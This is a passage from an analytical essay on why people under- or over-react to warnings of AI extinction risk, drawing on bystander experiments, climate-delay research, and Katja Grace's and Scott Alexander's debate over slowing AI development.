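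Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide between three unnamed disasters. People were good at favouring the disasters that money could do most about. But they divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model fitted to the first experiment's answers, people responded to the survival chances only about a quarter as strongly as they should have. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling people by what factor the whole budget would multiply each survival chance didn't help either. It seems to have confused them, since 59% of that group failed a basic check on whether they were following the task.

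This is good evidence of an error without a motive, since nobody has a stake in an unnamed disaster. It is less clear how much the error matters outside the experiment. Elga and colleagues tested members of the public, not officials, and assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. In practice the first dollars usually do the most good, which is a reason to spread money around. Not knowing the probabilities is another reason, but the participants were shown them on screen. The result also doesn't favour spending on AI in particular. Someone who puts the chance of surviving AI at 50% should give AI risk much more than an even share if money would help, but someone who puts that chance at 99.9% should usually spend the money elsewhere.

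### Why warnings of extinction may fail

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public to act on AI. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they want people to demand regulation. They point out that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and they blame three psychological barriers. They take all three from research on other subjects.

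The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about their own death, and become defensive about their existing views when something reminds them of it. This is a motive, so it belongs with motivated reasoning more than with the errors above. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each year would guess 11 times. This mistake would make a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI sound absurd, though a person who understands the arithmetic can still doubt that AI will keep doubling. The last barrier is that people engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

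Trippenbach and colleagues tested their conclusion on AI itself. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked could still persuade people. It also can't show which barrier was responsible. Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three barriers, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues report intense public interest in teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots.

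Warnings can change what people believe, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially. Kestin and Soares questioned 89 people before and after a talk by Soares on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. A third raised their estimate of the danger and 7% lowered it. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised it and nobody lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Neither study checked whether people did anything afterwards, so both results are compatible with the claim that such warnings don't mobilise the public.

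How people respond to a warning may also depend on what they already believe about the end of the world. In *End of world beliefs are common* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026), Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups. They asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

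Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk. Unregulated AI was among the technological ones, so the results are only partly about AI. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports that people who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them, such as martial law. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. That needn't be an error or a wish, since regulating AI won't prevent the end of the world if God has decided how it will happen.

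People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they also supported more extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can bear threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance of risk better than their support for extreme measures such as martial law. The survey can't show that the beliefs caused either response.

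### When it makes sense to discount a danger

Ignoring a danger that nobody has ever seen is often sensible. Most predicted catastrophes don't come, and acting on every warning would leave no time for anything else. *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, an interview in Nautilus, mentions speculation about the end of the world during the 1918 influenza, which killed millions but did not come close to ending humanity. Forecasts about AI have often been poor as well. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and says the figure later seemed to him like gibberish.

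Some errors also make people take speculative dangers too seriously. Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, since more things have to be true, but can make it feel more probable. In an experiment from the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. For the same reason, a detailed account of how AI takes over the world might seem more plausible than it should.

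Yudkowsky argues that a detailed account of why everything will be fine has the same weakness, because it may depend on several things all going right. He adds that extinction could happen in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If there were seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

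Failed predictions of extinction are also less reassuring than failed predictions of wars or epidemics, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

Heavily discounting a warning doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose experience suggested that one in 200 warnings of this kind is right. A 0.5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 40 million lives, which would justify a good deal of spending if the spending worked. But the same calculation would apply to the other 199 warnings, so someone would have to examine the evidence for each before deciding which to act on.

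## Silence in groups and the fear of looking foolish

People usually judge a warning partly by how others react to it, and those others are often doing the same. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment that put people in this position, and Yudkowsky later based an argument about AI on it.

### The smoke-filled room

Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Some were alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew what was going on, and others sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned.

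Yudkowsky gives the results in his early essay *Bystander Apathy*. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with actors. When students were in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). In the other five, nobody reported the smoke even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

If three people each behaved as they would alone, the chance that at least one reported the smoke would be 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For that to fall to 38%, each person's chance of acting would have to drop from 75% to about 15%, assuming they decide independently. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

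One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will take the trouble to act. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had people overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed that one or four people elsewhere could also hear it were slower to get help than those who believed they alone could. They couldn't see the other listeners, so they weren't copying anyone's calm, and nobody could watch them make a fuss. Diffusion of responsibility fits this result well, but it fits the smoke experiment less well because, as *Bystander Apathy* points out, the smoke threatened the students themselves.

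The students may instead have taken each other's calm as evidence. *Bystander Apathy* quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who observes that people like to appear poised, so in an unclear situation they glance around discreetly and see everyone else looking unworried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each member of a group hides a doubt or fear and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. People usually hide the fear to avoid embarrassment, but they need no motive to believe the others are calm, because that is a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

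The students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, and they didn't mention embarrassment. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, which can't be right given how much difference those people made. Latané and Darley inferred that the presence of others had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. But a student who was afraid of looking silly might also have settled on steam as a respectable reason to stay seated, so these accounts don't rule out embarrassment.

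The figures give a rough idea of how strongly other people's calm suggests safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a room has smoke in it, then hears over the phone that three people are sitting quietly inside. If each person reacted as people do when alone, all three would sit through smoke only 1.6% of the time, so their calm should lower the chance of smoke to about 1.5%. But groups in the experiment sat through it 62% of the time, so the same calm should lower the chance only to about 38%. It is still evidence of safety, though much weaker than it looks, so a researcher who worries about AI can't count colleagues' silence as support for the worry.

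### What happens in real emergencies

Many later experiments found that people help less when others are present, but the average effect is modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were actors doing nothing. It was also generally smaller in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise these sooner. The effect vanished or reversed only in some situations, so *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* overstates the finding when it cites this research as showing that the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies.

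Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and this was more likely when more people were there. The finding is good news for victims, who may need only one helper. It is also compatible with the older experiments, which used staged emergencies, because the average scene had 16 bystanders and fewer than four of them stepped in, and the study had no lone bystanders for comparison.

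A fight is easy to recognise, but the students in the smoke experiment had to work out what the smoke was. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports that people rated mild violence as less serious when the imagined scene had more passengers in it. If the presence of others matters most when it is unclear whether anything is wrong, people would be slow to speak up about a danger like AI risk. However, the students were strangers who had a few minutes and a questionnaire to finish, while people who work on AI have had years to talk to each other about its risks.

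### Why AI might have no fire alarm

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) to explain why people put off working on AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can.

Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He concludes that they hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for uncertainty about the fire. On his account, the alarm creates common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

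Yudkowsky argued that people who said in 2017 that AGI was too distant to justify safety work were waiting for a signal that would never come. Experts often think a technology is decades away when it is nearly there. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledged that other experts said "decades" and were right. He argued that experts can't tell which situation they are in, because someone who doesn't yet know how to build something can't tell how much is missing.

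He also doubted that confident statements about AGI being far off were based on real forecasts. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was that a robot couldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

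When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had come a long way or that chess was easier than it had looked. Yudkowsky thought the second conclusion was mostly right, and he expected that someone could make the same argument about every milestone short of AGI.

He suggests that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, should imagine that everybody else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, he says, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. But besides removing embarrassment, the imagined agreement would be a reason to trust one's own estimate more, and many plans work better when everyone joins in. A person who has no fear of ridicule could therefore also find it easier to act.

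Yudkowsky expected most people to keep feeling this uncertainty until it was too late. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted the choice he thought this left them: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

### Katja Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agrees in her long reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms*, that people respond less to danger when others are watching. But she doubts that a fire alarm solves this problem, even in an actual fire.

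In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited to be told what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. This evidence is anecdotal, and Grace isn't sure how well supported the restaurant story is. But it counts against Yudkowsky's account, because if alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, a person who hears one can't be certain everyone else will take it as permission to leave.

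Grace thinks fire alarms work in more ordinary ways, such as waking people up and making a noise that is hard to bear. In a school or student residence, someone in authority has already decided that everyone must go outside, so leaving doesn't make anyone look frightened. An alarm also lets a nervous person point to something other than their own sense of smell. Most of these effects come in degrees, and some already exist for AI. A researcher who would be embarrassed to say "this scares me" can cite the AI Impacts surveys instead.

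Grace also thinks that groups usually become worried gradually. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next slightly less embarrassing, and if there is nothing to find, the worry dies down. Public concern can grow the same way. A few scientists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and concern spread, despite opposition from colleagues, until it led to the Asilomar conference. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and bans followed, but people had been investigating before the report. Grace does not know of a moment in either case when everyone agreed that it was time to worry.

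The "fear shame hypothesis", as Grace calls it, is that people everywhere hold back from caution because they expect others to think less of them for being afraid. She feels this herself, and gives the example of being embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty mask where nobody else has one. After examining the evidence, though, she thinks the hypothesis is too narrow and may not describe a bias at all.

The students in the smoke experiment were in no danger, so the ones who stayed seated were right, even if partly by luck. Three people who are each unsure whether the smoke is dangerous may also have better grounds for staying than one unsure person with nobody to ask. People may be too jumpy when alone, and company may calm them to a sensible level. The seizure study also found the same slowness among people whom nobody else could see.

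Grace then lists actions that feel as difficult as leaving a smoky room but have nothing to do with looking scared, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation in front of a class, or getting up to investigate if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling past the window. She calls a person "groupstruck" when being watched hampers them in any of these ways. Such a person may simply dislike standing out or starting a conflict.

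The explanation that best matches Grace's intuitions is that doing something different implicitly asks others to follow. Someone who announces that she is leaving has made a bid for the group's deference, and if nobody follows, everyone sees it fail. This explanation and the fear shame hypothesis make different predictions about what happens if she says, "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if she was afraid of seeming fearful, because she has just confessed to it, but easier if she was afraid of seeming to give orders. Grace guesses that it would make leaving easier, but she hasn't tested this.

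She adds that plenty of people loudly express fears based on thin evidence. Once some people have left the building, they can support each other and look down on those still inside. A worried person can then join a group that approves of worrying, even if the other group laughs. Someone whom critics call a "doomer" may have many friends who share the fear. Silence in a smoky room is therefore a better model of early concern about AI than of a debate in which both sides are well established.

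### Which parts of the argument hold up

Yudkowsky's prediction that no milestone would settle whether AGI is close has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has managed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, all once proposed as signs that AGI was close, without any general agreement that it is.

Yudkowsky's claim that people would stay quiet without an alarm has held up less well. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI without waiting for one. He did allow that worrying might become respectable very shortly before the end, so he could still be right if AGI is now very near. But if it is decades away, concern became acceptable long before he expected.

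Grace objects most to the step from "there will be no alarm" to "act now". Almost no danger, real or imagined, has an alarm of the kind Yudkowsky describes, so the lack of one can't be a reason to act. People have to decide how much evidence is enough, and allow for the possibility that embarrassment is making them ask for too much. She suggests ways to reduce the pressure, such as having people discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large group. A company could also give someone the authority to halt a project on safety grounds, under rules it wrote before anyone had to worry about seeming afraid.

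On AI, she is closer to Yudkowsky than this suggests. She is more worried than most people, later wrote an essay on slowing AI down, and suspects that by the time everyone agrees to act it will be too late. Becoming worried gradually can generally work well but still be too slow for a particular danger.

### Early 2020

The first weeks of the Covid pandemic are a useful case because the danger was growing quickly and people recorded their views at the time. *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded when a friend asked him on 4 February how worried she should be about the virus. He recalls answering within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. By the second half of the month, friends whose judgment he respected had convinced him that millions of people might die, and he said so on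 Facebook. He took a few more weeks to feel that he should drop everything else and act. By the end of March, both parents of the friend who had asked him about the virus had the disease.

Deference to experts can explain Aaronson's first answer without any appeal to shame. He usually relies on mainstream authorities when he isn't an expert, which is a good policy most of the time, and they weren't alarmed yet. Deference explains his later delay less well, because by then he believed the forecast. Aaronson thinks his problem was more emotional than intellectual, and blames a fear of jeers. He may be right, but he was explaining himself afterwards, and people can misjudge their own motives, as the students in the smoke experiment did. He might also have been slow because a quantum computing theorist has no obvious job to do in a pandemic.

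Two commenters on his post described similar experiences. One said at a faculty lunch in mid-February that cancelling a large physics conference would be a good idea. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of department accused him of fear-mongering in front of everyone. The other tried on 9 March to predict how many Americans would die of the virus that year. He reasoned that everyone would catch it and 1% would die, which came to about 3 million. That sounded crazy to him, so he guessed 30,000 instead, and wrote at the time that he was chickening out.

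In late February one blogger tried to deal with the embarrassment directly by telling his readers that they had his permission to prepare, and that he had already risked his own reputation by doing so. He was more like the first person to get up in Grace's account, who makes it easier for the next, than like a fire alarm. Concern then spread within weeks without a single event that everyone accepted as the signal, which supports Grace's description of how groups become worried. But those weeks were the kind of delay that Yudkowsky feared, because an infection that doubles every few days can spread a long way in that time.

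The case is also unusually favourable to people who sound alarms, since they turned out to be right. One commenter asked Aaronson how many other people with a reputation for being unreliable had been wrong about the virus, given that somebody's guess will always come true. Aaronson replied that people who were right for good reasons deserve more trust, and that those who were wrong deserve less. That is a sensible way to decide whom to listen to next time, but it doesn't measure how often embarrassment stops people from overreacting. If the virus had died out, the professor at the faculty lunch would probably have forgotten the laughter, and Aaronson would have had nothing to apologise for. Finding out whether fear of ridicule makes people too slow on the whole would also require counting false alarms, and people write far fewer essays about them.

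## Accepting a danger and arguing against acting on it

Many of the students who stayed in the smoky room had decided that there was no fire. People can also accept that a danger is real but find reasons why they don't need to act on it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen called this implicatory denial. A person in literal denial rejects the facts, while a person in interpretive denial accepts that something is happening but describes it as something less bad.

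Cohen's research for an Israeli human rights organisation in the early 1990s found that interrogators routinely used violent and illegal methods on Palestinian detainees. In *States of Denial* (2001), he describes reactions of all three kinds to this research. The official response was partly that this didn't happen, and partly that something happened but it wasn't torture. Liberals were uneasy, but soon people were saying that abuses came with the situation and that nobody could do anything until there was a political solution.

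Implicatory denial doesn't have to involve an argument. Cohen grew up in South Africa knowing that something was deeply wrong there, but he couldn't be constantly aware of it, and his awareness switched off without his intending it. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard describes a rural Norwegian community where people knew about global warming and worried about it, yet found it an uncomfortable subject.

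According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, most well-off people in developed countries are guilty of some implicatory denial about the climate. The accusation is fair only if the facts give them reason to act. Someone who can't stop an asteroid isn't in denial if he carries on as normal. Anyone making the accusation therefore needs strong evidence that the danger is real and a good case that the person accused could do something useful about it.

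### Arguments for delay in climate policy

Researchers have studied such arguments most closely in climate policy, where many people accept the problem but disagree about the remedy. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. They began with arguments they knew from their own work, then refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries. They sorted the resulting twelve arguments by the question to which their proponents answer "no".

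| Question | Group | Arguments, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individuals should cut their own emissions; other countries emit more; others would take advantage if we went first |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | New technology will solve it; fossil fuel companies are part of the solution; our targets are already ambitious; measures should be voluntary |
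| Is acting desirable, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | It would hurt the poor; it would threaten living standards; strong policies would lose public support |
| Is it still possible? | Surrender | Society can't change that much; it is too late |

For example, the British politician Nigel Farage said that Britain produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide, so he didn't see why it should close its smelters and steelworks. The figure may be right, but every country with a small share could make the same argument, and together those countries produce a lot of carbon dioxide.

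Lamb and colleagues say these arguments often contain partial truths and people may offer them in good faith. They therefore describe the arguments without attributing motives to the people who use them. They didn't measure how often people use the arguments or whether the arguments change anyone's mind. An argument on the list can still be correct, since for some dangers it is too late to act.

Pflieger and De Pryck objected in 2023 that the same complaint about an unfair climate policy could come from an oil company that wants no policy or from a citizen who wants a fairer one. In *Intent in climate delay discourses* (2025), Lamb and Mattila responded with questions for judging whether a speaker means to cause delay. They ask whether the speaker would lose money from climate policy, acts consistently with their words, and has a history of denying the problem. They also treat it as a sign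 of intent if the speaker raises many objections quickly, leaves it unclear whether they want any action, or communicates for a living. Lamb and Mattila accept that such judgments are subjective and imprecise.

People who want action can cause delay too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of campaigners who insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps.

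### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People who dislike the remedy for a danger can also avoid it by doubting the danger. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this by changing the proposed remedy while keeping the claim about the problem the same. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a climate policy. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats. An experiment on violent home break-ins found a similar effect on the other side of politics. Supporters of gun control played down the problem when the proposed remedy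 was looser gun laws.

Everyone read the same claim, but Republicans may have trusted it less because the carbon tax made them think political opponents had written the text. The samples were also small, at 120 to 188 people. If the largest sample was split evenly by party and remedy, each percentage would be based on 47 people, and chance could move the 33-point gap by nearly 20 points either way.

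Larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. The researchers included Campbell and Kay. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. Solution aversion may well be real, but its effect is probably much smaller than 33 points.

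Somebody who hates regulation might lower their estimate of the danger from AI on hearing that the remedy is a government ban. People who have spent years warning about AI risk can't do that so easily. If they dislike the remedy, it is easier for them to keep believing in the danger and argue against the remedy.

### Grace's complaint

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that people in the AI safety community believed AI might kill everyone, yet in her experience they dismissed the idea of slowing it down almost without discussion. She parodies the conversation. Some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up because it is too hard. When others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

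Grace uses "slowing down" to mean making AI progress slower in general, moving money and people to less dangerous kinds of AI, or halting some work until there are good grounds to think it safe. For instance, researchers could agree on rules for when to pause, or governments could restrict the supply of computer chips. She thinks the first guess should be that such measures would probably help, though she doesn't claim to know this, and that people should think about them properly before rejecting them.

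She had collected many reasons for rejecting it, some of them from an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander had published earlier that year, Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The main ones were:

- Careful developers would slow down, and reckless ones or China would get there first.
- Worldwide coordination is practically impossible, and so is convincing enough people that the danger is real.
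- It would turn AI researchers, many of them friends, against the AI safety community.
- It is futile, because everyone would die a few years later anyway.
- Fast progress now is safer.
- Regulators don't understand advanced AI and would write the wrong rules.

Grace briefly answers some of these objections. She argues that ignorant regulators often slow things down, usually without meaning to, so their ignorance matters less if slowness is the aim. She also argues that a delay of a year or two has some value, since it gives safety researchers more time and gives politicians and the public a chance to change their minds.

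Grace suspects that some of the resistance to slowing down AI has less creditable causes. Someone who expects AI to bring very long and happy lives may not want to risk dying just before it arrives. Other people love technology and find it painful to side with the Luddites, or find creating a mind too interesting to oppose. Asking others to stop their work feels hostile. Some people hear "slow down AI", think of sabotage or terrorism, and drop the subject. Grace also suspects that some people habitually treat anything short of complete success as useless, and so see no point in a pause that can't last forever. That would be an error in reasoning, which people can make without any ulterior motive.

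These are guesses about unnamed people, based on her own conversations. Wanting to live long enough to benefit from AI isn't a bad reason, but someone who acts on it should admit it and not talk only about China.

Grace compares the people she argued with to a friend who says he would like to go to the beach, but mentions that a parcel is coming, that it might be windy and that his jacket needs washing. When somebody solves those problems, he says it is nearly dinner time. He may not want to go. In rationalisation, too, refuting the reasons doesn't change the choice. But Grace also reports that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them. If that impression is right, and they weren't just being polite, their views had depended at least partly on the reasons they gave.

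### Whether careful developers would lose a race

The race argument holds only if others are willing to build dangerous AI whatever careful developers do, it would be much worse for those others to build it first, and a campaign to slow AI would mainly slow the careful developers.

Alexander defends the last of these by pointing out that shaming campaigns hurt the companies most likely to respond to them. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asks whether people would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, likewise warned that efforts to slow AI could penalise careful developers. This is a strong objection to shaming and to asking staff to resign. It is weaker against a law that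 binds every company in a country, though Alexander replies that American law doesn't bind China.

Whether it matters who builds AI first depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If safety measures exist but are slow and expensive, a careful developer might use them when a careless one wouldn't. Grace points out that if nobody knows how to make the system safe, the good intentions of the people who switch it on will make little difference. Alexander admits that he made up his dates, and that a delay of thirty years instead of four might give researchers enough time to solve the problem.

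To examine the premise that rivals will build anyway, Grace uses a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units and nobody takes anything. One player's average results are:

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
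|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both build and one in which neither does, and both players prefer the second.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Against a rival who builds, building gives −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. Against a rival who holds back, building gives 9 − 20*p* and holding back gives 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 45%. Below 45%, this is an ordinary arms race in which each player should build regardless of what the other does, while above 90% each should hold back regardless of what the other does.

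Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If that loss is set at 1,000 units instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 0.9%, but the 90% threshold stays the same, because holding back doesn't prevent the disaster if the rival builds anyway. People who think extinction is far worse than losing a race should therefore be especially concerned with whether the rival is determined to build and whether anyone could talk the rival out of it. Someone who says "China will build it anyway" is assuming the answer to both questions. The game also leaves out any danger added by a second builder. If racing makes both sides careless, the case for joining in is even weaker.

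Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one case the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose. That player should still choose safety, even though AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom. This is mainly because Grace assumed that half of any safety work also protects the rival's system, and a safer system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by the player. The result would not hold if the rival ignored the research. She thinks the models probably aren't very good but are better than the intuitions people use to justify racing.

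### Falling out with the laboratories

Alexander describes a sort of alliance between the AI safety community and the AI companies, which pay for safety teams and let them study the newest models. Most AI researchers are neutral or friendly towards safety work, but if the community tried to stop AI research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected a push for regulation to fail and make enemies.

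Some people object on moral grounds that asking for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends. Grace replies that researchers have no right to endanger everyone, and that many of them don't want to. She finds it odd to call it cooperation when one side keeps quiet about what it wants and the other goes on building. She thinks people should say so if their real worry is that the companies would retaliate. She also points out that most people are outside the AI safety community, so others could campaign even if its members have to keep quiet.

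The moral objection is therefore weak, but the practical one may be right. Losing access to the newest models would be a real disadvantage, and outsiders might not campaign well without help from people who understand the subject. People could have tested how the companies would respond by making a small request. Self-interest is easiest to suspect in the practical objection, since the people giving the advice would lose friends and perhaps jobs by ignoring it, but that suspicion doesn't help predict what the companies would have done.

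### Whether faster progress is safer

Several people told Grace that AI should advance quickly for now. One argument is that safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones. If the world can delay AI only by a limited amount, it should therefore wait to do so until the systems are nearly dangerous, when a year of research is most useful.

Shah raised a related problem that people in the field call an overhang. If developers stop training larger systems while chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the first system after the pause may be far more capable than the last one before it. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a developer who paused for four years could buy four times as much computing power for the same money. A sudden jump in capability would give people less chance to notice problems while they were still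 small.

The overhang argument assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and that the pause ends abruptly. Both could well be true of a ban on large training runs, but they are much less likely to be true of a limit on chip production, another measure on Grace's list. A ban that governments lifted in stages would also produce a smaller jump in capabilities. Overhang is therefore a good reason to prefer some ways of slowing AI to others, but it is a reason against slowing AI at all only if the better ways are unavailable.

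The argument for saving delay for later assumes that using some now leaves less. That might be true of a company with a fixed lead over its competitors. It is less clear for governments and the public, who might find a second restriction easier to accept after living with the first, or might lose patience. Grace thinks all these considerations could go either way and doesn't try to settle them. But anyone who relies on this argument is committed to slowing AI later, and should be preparing to do so and able to say roughly when.

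### A double standard of ambition

Grace's strongest charge, which doesn't depend on her being right about any of these points, is that people in the AI safety community apply different standards to technical and political projects. She says they treat a technical problem that looks almost impossible as a reason for a heroic effort, but take the same difficulty in a political problem as a reason not to start. If Yudkowsky had taken that attitude to technical work in 2005, she says, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

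Alexander had already conceded a similar point. He wrote that an agreement with China sounded really hard, but that when he said so to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligent AI safe, and he accepted their point.

Someone could still have good reasons for treating technical and political work differently. A mathematician may be much better at mathematics than at diplomacy. A small group might solve a technical problem alone, while a treaty needs the consent of people who don't care what the group thinks. A political failure may also do more damage. Suppose a technical project and a political campaign each have a 5% chance of achieving something worth 100 units. A failed project does no harm, but a failed campaign makes enemies and leaves things 6 units worse. The project is then worth 5 units on average and the campaign is worth 0.05 × 100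 − 0.95 × 6 = −0.7, so only the project is worth trying.

However, a person can use this defence only if they have estimated the harm, and Grace complains that hardly anyone had done so. Technical projects can do harm too. Alexander recounts how people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks that founding OpenAI probably started a race. The founders weren't always the people who rejected political campaigns, but a community that tolerated the risk of founding AI companies can't easily say that it avoided campaigning out of caution.

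Grace also thinks restraint is more common than people assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, though no treaty binds all the countries that could. Society has also held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. These examples are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because it is easier to hold back a technology before companies and armies depend on it. That difficulty was a reason to start early, so it is a poor excuse for not having considered restraint.

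### Whether people had really ignored the idea

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, replied that Grace had put very different activities under one name, including raising the alarm, limiting access to computing power, agreeing on good practice and releasing systems more carefully, and that many people were already working on them. He agreed that there was little work on slowing AI in the stricter sense of reducing how fast its capabilities improve. He also thought that a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out held back progress on safety more than unwillingness to give up speed did.

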